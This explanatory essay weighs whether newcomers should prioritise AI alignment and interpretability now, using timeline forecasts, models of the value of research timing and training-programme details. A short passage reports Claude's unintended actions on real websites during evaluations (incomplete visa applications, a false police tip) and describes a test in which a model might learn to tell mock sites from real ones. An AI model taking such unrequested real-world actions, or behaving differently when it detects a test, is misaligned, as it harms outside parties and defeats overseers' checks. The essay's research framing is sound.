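# Whether new researchers should prioritise alignment and interpretability now

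## What the question asks and what a reader needs to know first

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. Mechanistic interpretability, or interpretability for short, is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. The two overlap because many people take up interpretability hoping it will help with alignment. Both fields are small, and some people in them urge students and career changers to join soon because they think early work shapes what follows.

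At a Stanford conference in June 2026, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), recommended interpretability and safety, among other directions, to young researchers. According to the Chinese-language account in Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), Sohl-Dickstein thinks AI is still early in a period of exponential growth, so one person's choice of research direction could have a long-lasting effect on how artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of human thinking) develops. This gives beginners a reason to enter the field soon, but the talk also gave them reason to question what they would do there. Sohl-Dickstein warned that a single prompt might soon produce a result that takes a researcher two years, and that if AGI is three years away, the usual path from PhD to tenure is no longer a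 safe plan.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says "new researchers should work on alignment now" is usually making three claims at once:

1. Alignment matters.
2. Work on alignment is worth more now than the same work would be later.
3. A new researcher in particular should do it, in preference to whatever else that person could do.

The importance of alignment does not settle whether new researchers should prioritise it now. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judged most current language models to be fairly well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. If the hard part lies in systems that do not exist yet, one reader will conclude that the work must start early because it is hard, and another that nobody can do it properly until there is something to study.

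People who agree that alignment is important also disagree about which work serves it. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, replying to Braun (2026) in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, wrote that interpretability had probably been "pretty bad for the AI safety field overall". His complaint was that the same people could have done other safety work instead. This objection could apply even if interpretability research consistently produced sound results.

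One can also recommend an alignment job at a leading AI company to a newcomer without first settling whether the work does good on balance. Halberstadt (2026) does this in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* The paper describes an ongoing dispute over "prosaic" alignment, which is work on getting today's kind of model to behave. Critics say its methods will probably fail on much more capable systems, so the work mainly helps companies ship products faster. Defenders say it teaches researchers about alignment and should at least make the next generation or two of AI safe enough to help with the research. Halberstadt thinks this dispute matters a great deal to an independent researcher choosing a topic, but hardly at all to someone with a job offer from a leading AI company, because an equally good engineer who cares less about catastrophe would otherwise take the post.

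### What the work looks like

In October 2026 Anthropic published a report on Claude's actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of press coverage, mentions two that nobody at Anthropic had intended: incomplete visa applications on a State Department site and a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide.

An alignment researcher could start from a case like this by building a harmless copy of it: a mock website, a task that the model cannot finish without submitting a form, and an instruction not to submit anything. The researcher runs the model a few hundred times, counts how often it submits the form anyway, then changes something in the training and counts again. Interpreting a lower count is harder, because it might mean that the model now follows instructions of this kind or that it has become better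 at telling mock websites from real ones. The researcher has to devise further tests to find out which.

For interpretability the standard small example is modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face: on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 comes to 2. Researchers trained a small network to do sums of this sort, and it learned to get them right without anyone supplying a method. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite the case to show how foreign a network's solution can be. Where a person would add and carry, the network had arrived at a strategy based on Fourier transforms, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. Roughly, the network turns each number into an angle, represents the angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two of them with an identity from school trigonometry:

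cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

Adding two numbers becomes turning a dial twice. A full turn returns the dial to its starting point, as clock arithmetic requires.

Sharkey and colleagues divide this kind of reverse engineering into three steps. The researcher breaks the network into parts, forms a hypothesis about what each part does, and tests the hypothesis. In the clock example, that means finding the parts that carry the sine and cosine waves, writing down the formula they appear to compute, and then deleting those waves to see whether the sums go wrong. Even the first step is hard in large language models, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things and nobody has a well-founded way of choosing better parts. Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers understand a network's decision-making when they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict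 what it will do, or to reach another practical goal such as controlling it more precisely. An interpretability researcher would try to settle the question about the form-submitting model by looking inside it for a computation that registers whether the website is a mock.

### Deadline, marginal value, leverage, replaceability

Arguments about the value of a person's work rely on four terms, which one example can illustrate. The philosopher Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, used it in a 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. A town lies below a volcano, and experts disagree about whether the volcano will erupt within a year or in ten years or more. Suppose the townspeople have started digging an earthwork to divert the lava.

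For people building an earthwork against a volcanic eruption, the deadline is the eruption, because an earthwork finished a week later protects nobody. In alignment, the deadline is the date when AI systems powerful enough to cause catastrophe first exist, because the research must be usable by then.

Marginal value is the value that one more unit of work adds, given the work others do. It can be small even when a cause is enormously important. Suppose twenty diggers give an earthwork a 40% chance of holding, and forty would give it a 50% chance. Averaged over all forty, each digger contributes 1.25 percentage points. But someone who joins when twenty are already digging adds only about half a point, and that is the figure a newcomer should care about.

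Leverage is how much a unit of effort changes the final outcome, compared with the same effort spent elsewhere or at another time. Suppose a town plans to build an earthwork to protect itself from lava. A day spent deciding where the earthwork should run, before anyone has dug, may help the town more than a day of digging a month later. That day may also be wasted if the lava comes down the other side of the mountain. Ord distinguishes five such effects of timing, some of which favour early work and some late.

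Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work anyway. If a digger stays at home and a neighbour who digs 80% as much takes the shovel, the digger's presence would have been worth a fifth of that half point, or 0.1. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours popularised this argument with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations, most of which another surgeon would have performed. It later gave the idea less weight. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) explains that when a person turns down a skilled job, the employer often finds no suitable substitute and leaves the post empty.

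People disagree about which of these descriptions fits alignment jobs. A commenter who goes by RationalElf told Halberstadt that leading companies sometimes leave alignment roles unfilled or give them to clearly weaker candidates. RationalElf added that if the replacements were just as good, safety-minded people would have a reason to do something else. Halberstadt answered that an equally talented replacement would work on whatever helps the employer release its current model, which is often different from what reduces the risk of catastrophe. Replaceability therefore depends on what the replacement would work on as well as how able they are.

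### Who is new, and what else they could do

"New researcher" can mean a student choosing a thesis topic or first job, someone with ten years in software or physics who wants to change field, or someone who has already won a place in one of the training programmes through which outsiders now reach research posts. MATS runs a 12-week research sprint with a mentor, pays $1,250 a week plus $2,000 a week for computing, and offers an optional extension of 6 to 12 months. ARENA, a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London, teaches engineers the skills that such programmes look for. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley lasts five months and requires no previous experience in AI safety. These details come from cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), which also cites an estimate that the selective full-time programmes accept 3% to 10% of applicants, so most people control only whether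 they prepare and apply.

Whether a newcomer should do alignment research depends on what they would do otherwise. Halberstadt's alternative was an ordinary software job, and the advice to take an alignment role was for people in that position. Halberstadt thinks anyone with a more useful post in AI safety should keep it.

Policy work is probably the nearest alternative. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, offers three-month fellowships to early-career people and to established professionals new to the subject (*Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*, 2025). 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* also lists AI security, hardware expertise, advocacy, grantmaking and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training others). Some people would rather work on slowing AI down. Herd and cousin_it debated that choice in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*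 (2026) and largely came to agree. Others may reasonably prefer a different field, such as pandemic prevention or global health, because of their abilities or convictions.

A newcomer can also plan to work on alignment later. The usual reason is to build skills first, and 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research career review* warns that the roles are hard to get without them. How much value the delay loses depends on how soon transformative AI arrives. In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord counts a PhD and a major career change among the projects that take some years to produce results. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a plan that needs five years to produce results keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Someone who thought the chance was four in five would keep 20%, and would be foolish to start a PhD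 for this purpose.

### When the deadline might fall

Current forecasts vary widely. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Ord told Wiblin that the median for transformative AI was 2038, and the essay gives an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which answered in April and May 2026, gave later dates. The median was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records at prediction). Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to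 which the panel gave an 80% chance.

These people are predicting when different events will happen. Legg's minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can do. Legg expects full AGI, which includes feats like devising new scientific theories, three to six years after that. The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Ord's transformative AI is capable of taking over the world and is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. Ord chose that threshold because it marks "the deadline for alignment", which makes it the most relevant of the three to someone planning research.

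Different definitions account for some of the spread. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, Legg's timetable puts full AGI between about 2031 and 2034, which is not so far from Ord's 2038. Definitions may also explain why the panel's date is later than Ord's, although Ord's milestone, a system that could take over the world, sounds more demanding. Ord thinks a newly trained superintelligent system could still lack the experience that senior jobs require, and might need anything from six months to 20 years to acquire it. Forecasters still disagree about speed, and recent predictions are some evidence against the late dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated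 it. But 18 months is a short test for a forecast about the 2040s, and the results give no reason to settle on any one year.

The practical difference is large. MATS and LASR Labs, a similar programme in London, had both closed their winter rounds by October 2026, so someone who decides in December to start "now" will probably join a cohort in summer 2027. With the longer MATS extension, they would still be in training in 2028. Legg sees a 50% chance that minimal AGI will have arrived by then, while Ord's median date will still be about ten years away.

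## How the value of research depends on when it is done

The value of a year of alignment research may depend heavily on how long before the deadline it is done. Most of the theory comes from two Oxford researchers who wrote when nearly everyone thought the deadline was decades away. Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, recommended building up the field first and leaving most technical research for later. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster.) Owen Cotton-Barratt replied in 2015 that some technical research should start at once, in case the deadline came early. Both arguments give newcomers a reason to start now, but Ord's mostly supports starting with work other than research.

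### Ord's five effects

Suppose someone who considers AI the largest existential risk spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. Ord lists several ways part of that work could be wasted. Another risk might turn out to be more serious, the researcher might have picked the wrong part of the AI problem, mainstream AI researchers might have done the work anyway, or policy might have been the better thing to work on. The researcher could not have known any of this at the start, but could have found out by waiting. Ord calls this nearsightedness, because threats are harder to make out the further away they are. It is the only one of the five effects that favours later work. A later example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which dates from 2017, so nobody could have studied the inside of one in 2014.

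Course setting is work that changes the direction of later effort. For example, a movement might be training specialists in one particular risk when it should be training generalists, and the sooner someone notices, the less time it loses. Ord counted his own essay as course setting.

Self-improvement includes education, better organisation and political influence, as long as the gain lasts and is easy to maintain. People who are going to get a degree should get it early, when they have more working years left to use it.

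Growth means turning labour now into more labour later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can do much better, since recruits can recruit others. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred extra hours later. The compounding stops once the people who are easiest to interest have joined. Growing too fast can also change a movement's values or make it collapse.

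Serial depth is the number of research steps that people must do one after another. Builders cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, and deep research may be similar, in which case hiring many people near the end will not make up for a late start. Ord was less certain of this effect than of any other, and the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most, so they give little reason to start three decades ahead.

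Ord wrote that it was "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and also quite plausible that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. The essay is a little unclear about what the second figure is relative to. If Ord meant ten times the value of later research, then an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of technical work that year. Neither number comes from a calculation, so they are best read as a sign of how large Ord thought the effects of timing could be.

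Based on these numbers, Ord advised people to spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and to leave most of the research on specific risks to the decades after that. He expected the best career advice to change over time, from movement building, to accumulating flexible resources such as money and influence, to specialist technical work.

Ord did allow for some early research that might show whether a risk was credible, make the subject respectable enough to attract mainstream academics, or give a young movement something concrete to raise money with. He justified this research by its effect on the field's growth or direction. A student who followed his advice in 2014 could therefore have written a technical paper to draw people into the field, but should not have expected the paper itself to be much use when the deadline came.

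### What happens as the interval shrinks

Ord assumed it would be 25 to 35 years before most of the risk arrived. He based this on a survey that Müller and Bostrom published in full in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Ord took 2040 from the full group and 2050 from a subgroup of leading AI researchers.

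The central date has barely changed since then, with Ord's median in the Forethought essay at 2038. But twelve years have passed, so the time remaining has fallen from about 26 years in 2014 to about 12 now.

Growth suffers most from this. Effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year, according to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one extra recruit leads to further recruits at the same rate. By the deadline that one person will have become:

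| Years until the deadline | At 10% a year | At 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (the middle of Ord's 2014 range) | 17 people | about 800 people |
| 12 (Ord's 2026 median) | 3 people | 15 people |
| 3 | 1.3 people | 2 people |

The figure of 800 is not credible, because no movement sustains that growth rate for thirty years. The lower rows are more useful. Ord's tenfold return takes about 24 years at 10% annual growth and a little over 10 years at 25%. In 2014 there was time for either. Someone who now plans around 2038 needs the faster rate to hold for almost the whole period, and the last recruits still have to learn the work before they can contribute. With three years left, recruiting at best doubles the effort.

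Early technical research also loses less of its value when the deadline is closer. Ord's figure of "less than a tenth" applied to research done a generation ahead of the deadline, and the essay gives no figure for shorter waits. But most of the reasons behind it are weaker at twelve years than at thirty, because there is less time for the problem to change, for others to do the work anyway, or for somebody to build tools that would make it easy. Both effects of a shorter interval therefore favour technical research, which is also the last step in Ord's own sequence of career advice.

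How far along that sequence the field should be is a matter of judgement. Ord's 2026 forecast is broad enough to still leave room for projects that take a decade to pay off. When a curator revived Ord's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum after twelve years and asked whether the community had divided its effort well, one commenter answered that the community was still short of the talent that big problems require, and that it had several times taken people and money away from projects that were helping it grow. That is one person's impression, but Ord's advice could have been right in 2014 even if nobody followed it very far.

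Funders face a similar problem, and some have modelled it more carefully. In the simple model of *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a philanthropist who thinks AGI is very unlikely this decade should invest the money and spend nothing on research yet. The best plan shifts from investing to research as the expected date gets closer. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, concluded that funders should be spending at least 5% of their capital each year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%, when they were spending 3% at most. In most cases, though, the best schedule was only 5% to 15% better than the simple policy of spending the interest. The timing of spending may therefore matter much less than Ord's multiples suggest.

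A person's labour is harder to save up than money. Someone who waits a year before doing alignment research can use that year for training, which counts as self-improvement, or for recruiting others, which counts as growth. If they spend it in an unrelated job, most of that year's labour is lost to the field.

### Research that takes a fixed number of years

Ord was unsure about serial depth, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, thinks it is the main constraint. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), he offered a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 are divided into five-year pieces that can be done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that can also be done in parallel, but each takes 25 years however many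 people work on it.

If AGI is 26 years away in this model, anything that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if all 900 years of the other work get done in exchange. Soares was arguing against researchers who make AI more capable and excuse it by saying that their work helps alignment even more. But the model also matters to students choosing a career, because it means that some research won't be ready unless it starts long before the deadline.

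To explain why some research might take 25 years, Soares points to work like Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which required someone to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. Technical fields also tend to build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained in those ideas but not attached to them, finds better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of that, even a large and well-funded field could not fit them into five years.

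The argument does not apply equally to all alignment research. Soares thinks theory is the serial part, and that observing how current systems behave is easier to split among many people. The clearest example of work that many people could share is studying an artificial mind with good transparency tools, which comes close to describing interpretability. Someone convinced by the serial-time argument therefore has much less reason to start early on interpretability than on theory. One commenter disagreed, saying that parts of interpretability are also serial, such as working out how to interpret transformers in the first place.

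Other commenters disputed the premise. One noted that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering speeds up a great deal when enough people work on it, as it does in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, though a great many engineers can help once somebody has worked out how to do it. Another commenter thought that a full theory might not be needed. If AI improves slowly enough, researchers could keep practical alignment methods one step ahead of each new generation of systems and use the aligned systems to help with the next. People would then never have to finish the long pieces of research themselves.

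In *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), Ryan Kidd of MATS drew almost the opposite lesson from the shortage of time. He argued that if the existing teams may not have enough years left, the field should run more teams in parallel, on agendas that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. This helps if nobody knows which approach will turn out to be quick, but it would not shorten work that takes 25 years.

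If the deadline is 2038, the current median forecast, then the 25-year piece of research in Soares's toy model would finish thirteen years too late, and starting it this year instead of next year would make no difference. Serial depth gives the strongest reason to hurry when the time left is only just longer than the work requires. Anyone who uses serial depth to urge newcomers to start now has to think that the longest sequence is shorter than the toy model's, that the deadline will be later than the median forecast, or that someone will manage to delay it. Soares considered even 25 years fast for this kind of rethinking, and would put a good deal of weight on not bringing the deadline forward.

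### Why an early deadline rewards each unit of work more

Ord compared doing research now with doing it later, as if the deadline were roughly known. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) considered an uncertain deadline. Only people working today can prepare for an early deadline, while many others will be able to prepare for a late one. Today's researchers will therefore have done a large part of all the work if the deadline is ten years away, but only a small part if it is fifty years away. How much this matters depends on how the chance of success rises with the total amount of work.

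The reasoning for that step comes from an earlier piece by Cotton-Barratt, the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Imagine that alignment has a threshold: below a certain amount of work nobody solves it, and above that amount somebody does. Nobody knows where the threshold is, even to within a factor of ten. Say it lies somewhere between *a* and *b* researcher-years, and that every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it. The chance that a total of *x* researcher-years will be enough is then:

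chance of success = ln(*x*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

These returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the total adds the same amount to the chance of success, whether it starts from 200 researcher-years or 20,000. With *a* = 100 and *b* = 100,000 (chosen for easy arithmetic), each doubling adds ten percentage points, and the chance of success is one in three at 1,000 researcher-years and two in three at 10,000.

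The value of one extra unit is the slope of this curve:

extra chance per unit = 1 / (*x* · ln(*b*/*a*))

The term ln(*b*/*a*) is a constant, so the marginal value is proportional to 1/*x* and falls to a tenth if others do ten times as much work. In the example, one more researcher-year is worth about 1 chance in 6,900 if the total is 1,000, and about 1 in 69,000 if the total is 10,000.

*x* stands for all the work that anyone will have done by the deadline, most of which may not have been done yet. An early deadline leaves less time for work to accumulate, so *x* is smaller and each unit of work adds more value. A scenario that is a fifth as likely as another can therefore deserve more attention if it will receive a tenth as much work.

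This holds only when total effort is between *a* and *b*. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that includes a long, predictable part, say 1,000 units of routine work. Extra effort is worth nothing if the total stays below 1,000, because the task can't be finished. Soares's 25-year pieces set a similar minimum, but in calendar time. If someone thinks a ten-year deadline leaves no chance of success, the fact that few people are preparing for it gives them no reason to do so. People who accept Cotton-Barratt's argument and people who don't probably disagree mainly about whether effort can reach such minimums.

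### Two models and two answers

To see how the effects add up, Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at two scenarios. In "AI soon", roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years. In "AI later", it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. Cotton-Barratt admitted that the cut-off was somewhat arbitrary. The value of a little extra work on a scenario is the probability of the scenario times the chance that the extra work makes the difference, and with logarithmic returns the ratio between the two scenarios becomes:

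value of soon / value of later = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)

Here *p* is the probability of each scenario, *n* is how relevant work done today would be to it, and *r* is the total work it will eventually receive. The last fraction is upside down because of the 1/*x* rule. Ord's nearsightedness was a reason against doing technical research early, but through the relevance term it is also a reason to aim such research at an early deadline, because people can see more clearly what would help.

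This first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later, which Cotton-Barratt did not believe. The second model goes to the other extreme. Total work on each scenario grows exponentially and feeds on itself, so that someone who adds 1% to the total today will have added 1% to it at every later date. Under logarithmic returns, an extra 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline falls. The size of the final total drops out, and what remains is how cheap it is to add 1% today:

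value of soon / value of later = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S)

where *h* is the work already done on each. The less anyone has done, the cheaper it is to add 1%.

The inputs came from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Cotton-Barratt worked:

| Input | Individual estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon/later | eight estimates, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
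| Relevance of today's work, soon/later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Eventual total work, later/soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, later/soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work aimed at AI soon was worth about three times as much as extra work aimed at AI later, even though AI soon was less than a quarter as likely. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work aimed at AI later was worth about 1.5 times as much as extra work aimed at AI soon. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

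These numbers are very uncertain. Eight colleagues estimated the probabilities after a discussion, and five estimated each of the other inputs without one. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest answer to every question and 153 with the highest. No single person may have held either combination of answers, but Cotton-Barratt noted that swapping one colleague's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion. The firmest finding was that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one will often be better than an ordinary opportunity in the other. Cotton-Barratt also thought people might avoid preparing for an early deadline for a worse reason, which is that it is hard to ask someone to give twenty years to work that will very likely look like a waste of time afterwards.

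The argument also depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt pointed out. Cotton-Barratt's companion piece on whole fields of research gives some evidence for it: the number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly in a straight line while spending on them grew exponentially, as expected under logarithmic returns. But the same piece cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors and found a logarithmic relationship only in mature fields. In young fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total. Cotton-Barratt was unsure how well this count measures progress, but alignment is surely a young field, so the square-root pattern might apply to it.

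If progress follows a square root, the marginal value falls as 1/√*x*, and the tenfold difference in total work is worth a factor of only about 3.2. Returns could diminish more slowly still. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the large funder Open Philanthropy has modelled the returns to donations through the charity evaluator GiveWell with a marginal value that falls as 1/*x* to the power 0.375, although it treats grantmaking as logarithmic by default. Charity spending is a loose comparison for alignment research, but it makes a useful third case. Putting each curve into the first model gives:

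| How marginal value falls | Soon/later with the 2015 odds (0.22) | Soon/later with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/*x* (logarithmic) | 3.3 | 15 |
| 1/√*x* (square root) | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 1/*x*^0.375 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

So the case for AI soon in 2015 depended on the shape of the curve. A square root would have removed the advantage entirely.

### The same models with today's odds

The right-hand column of that table shows the results if AI soon and AI later are equally likely and the other inputs stay the same. The first model's ratio rises from 3.3 to 15. The growth model's rises from 0.66 to 3, so it no longer favours AI later. These figures illustrate how much depends on the odds, and 15 is not an estimate of anything in 2026.

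Even odds are reasonable to try, however. If we count from 2026 instead, the boundary between soon and later moves to 2046. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, which puts almost exactly half the probability on each side of that boundary. It warns, though, that answers to such surveys change a lot with the wording of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a slightly later median of 2050. If AGI arrives this century, they see a 25% chance of it by 2039, and linear interpolation from there to 2050 gives about a 41% chance before 2046. That makes the odds roughly 0.7 and the two ratios about 10 and 2.

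Some forecasters would give much higher odds. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), one contributor gives an 80% chance that by January 2035 a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. That milestone is easier to reach than human-level AI, and the forecast assumes that AI development proceeds as fast as the technology allows. Anyone who expected human-level AI on a similar schedule would put the odds at 4 to 1 or higher.

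The other three inputs have surely changed since 2015 too, and some of the changes bring the ratios back down. Many more people now work on alignment, and many of them are preparing for an early deadline. Ord's essay for Forethought describes the professional community as already hedging strongly towards early AI, and possibly betting on it. This makes the AI-soon scenario less neglected than it was. In the first model, with even odds, its advantage would disappear only if it received one and a half times as much total work as the later scenario. That seems unlikely, because the later scenario has many more years for work to be done. Future AI labour could widen the gap in total work further if most of it arrives in the later scenario.

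The growth model's conclusion is less robust. If AI soon and AI later are equally likely, the model favours work aimed at AI soon only if people have so far done more work aimed at AI later. In 2015, the median colleague thought they had done three times as much. Ord's description suggests that more of the work may now be aimed at AI soon. If so, the growth model again favours work aimed at AI later, whatever the first model's result.

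The relevance of current research is probably a stronger reason to focus on scenarios where human-level AI arrives soon than it was in 2015. If human-level AI arrives within a few years, it will most likely resemble the systems that researchers can experiment on today, and researchers in 2015 had nothing comparable. If it arrives in the 2060s, today's experiments may have little to do with it.

Cotton-Barratt favoured direct research if AI arrives soon, possibly with strong assumptions about what the AI will look like so that at least some cases are solved. If AI arrives later, he favoured work such as encouraging other people into AI safety careers, which could take decades to have an effect. As the odds of AI arriving soon rise, the models give a newcomer more reason to do technical research and less to follow Ord's 2014 advice.

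### Whether a newcomer can reach the early deadlines

Extra work towards an early deadline is worthwhile only if the person can do something useful before it arrives. Forethought's January 2026 note, by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, is the most recent reply to the claim that short timelines deserve extra effort because so few people can act on them. The note sets aside how likely each scenario is and compares the value of acting in worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. MacAskill and Taylor accept that early scenarios are more neglected, but in later ones the field has longer to grow and to understand the problem, and the world that survives may also be better.

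Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the value of that future and found it 30% to 50% higher if automation comes by 2035 than if it comes by 2027, mainly because a handful of people are less likely to seize power during a slower transition. On these figures, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points in that scenario. Their ratios were similar even though their underlying estimates differed widely. For 2035, Taylor's multiplier on the value of the future was 0.27 and MacAskill's was 0.068. They also wrote that making the estimates on another day could easily have changed which scenario they rated higher.

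Forethought judges that researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start immediately probably meet that threshold and should lean towards short timelines. Funders should look to scenarios nearer 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well without time to train and absorb new people. That reason applies even more strongly to newcomers, who need the training themselves. Someone who joins next summer's cohort will barely have started by a 2027 deadline.

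With a 2035 deadline, the same person could train for two years and still have about six years for research. If the field's output grows by 10% to 25% a year, it will do about 4 to 11 times as much work between now and the end of 2045 as between now and the end of 2035. By the 1/*x* rule, each of those six years would then add about 4 to 11 times as much to the chance of success with a 2035 deadline as with a 2045 one. This ignores the work already done, which would narrow the gap.

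## Whether early work shapes what comes later

Cotton-Barratt's growth model holds only if later researchers build on early work instead of starting again. Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to persist because later work builds on them, even when another choice would have been better. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which survives because typists have learned it and manufacturers supply what typists know. People who advise joining alignment early often assume that research is path-dependent too.

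### How early work could last

Shared tools and tests can outlast the people who made them. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) reports that the most-cited article in molecular biology is a 1976 description of a way to measure small amounts of protein, and that it had ranked first every year since 1982. The image-recognition test ImageNet had a comparable effect in AI. When, in 2012, a neural network called AlexNet did far better on it than any earlier system, much of the field turned to deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. Researchers keep using a common test because it lets them compare results. They drop it once models get nearly everything right, or when a new kind of model makes it irrelevant. An alignment benchmark from 2026 could be dropped early for either reason.

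Early researchers also decide what counts as the problem, and their definition can last because it makes some questions much easier to study than others. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that biologists were still neglecting highly promising human genes that they had the technology to study. The choice of which genes to study had become noticeably more fixed by about 2000. Possible reasons include the supply of laboratory materials, grant patterns and junior researchers' career prospects, all of which favour genes that have already been studied. Similarly, an alignment student finds it easier to pick a topic that comes with a dataset, open code and a supervisor who knows it. But a change in how AI works can make an early definition of the problem obsolete.

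Researchers can also influence later work through their students. Their training affects what the students go on to teach, unless the students leave the field or their own experiments convince them that their teacher was wrong.

AI companies may adopt a practice that started as research. Once a company has built its training process around a method, hired people who know it and sold products that depend on it, switching is expensive. The best time to influence the company is before this happens, and that period may be short. Companies will still abandon a method when something cheaper works as well, so a safety practice that costs money and brings in no customers is the least likely to last.

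### What happened to early papers in other fields

Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, tested a simple model of why some papers get far more citations than others. The model assumes that researchers are more likely to cite a paper the more citations it already has. The first papers in a field get cited because there is little else to cite, and those citations attract more. Quality plays no part. The average number of citations a paper receives is then:

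citations = *r* × (*t*^(−1/(*α* − 1)) − 1)

Here *t* is the paper's place in publication order, from 0 for the first to 1 for the most recent, and *r* and *α* are constants that Newman fitted to the data. With the values for his main example (*r* = 6.38 and *α* = 2.28), the expected number of citations is about 227 for a paper 1% of the way through the sequence, about 32 at 10%, and about 5 at the midpoint.

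That example consisted of 2,407 physics papers on the theory of networks from 1998 to 2008. The earliest tenth averaged 101 citations each, the next tenth 26 and the last tenth 0.08. Newman assembled the collection by taking five well-known early papers and adding the papers that cited them, so some of the advantage comes from how he chose the papers, although those five are only a small part of the earliest tenth. Papers on "strange matter", a topic in particle physics, showed a similar pattern over 24 years. *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) compared pairs of similar physics papers and also found an advantage for the earlier one. This makes it less likely that Newman's early papers were cited more just because they were better, though an earlier paper also has longer to collect citations.

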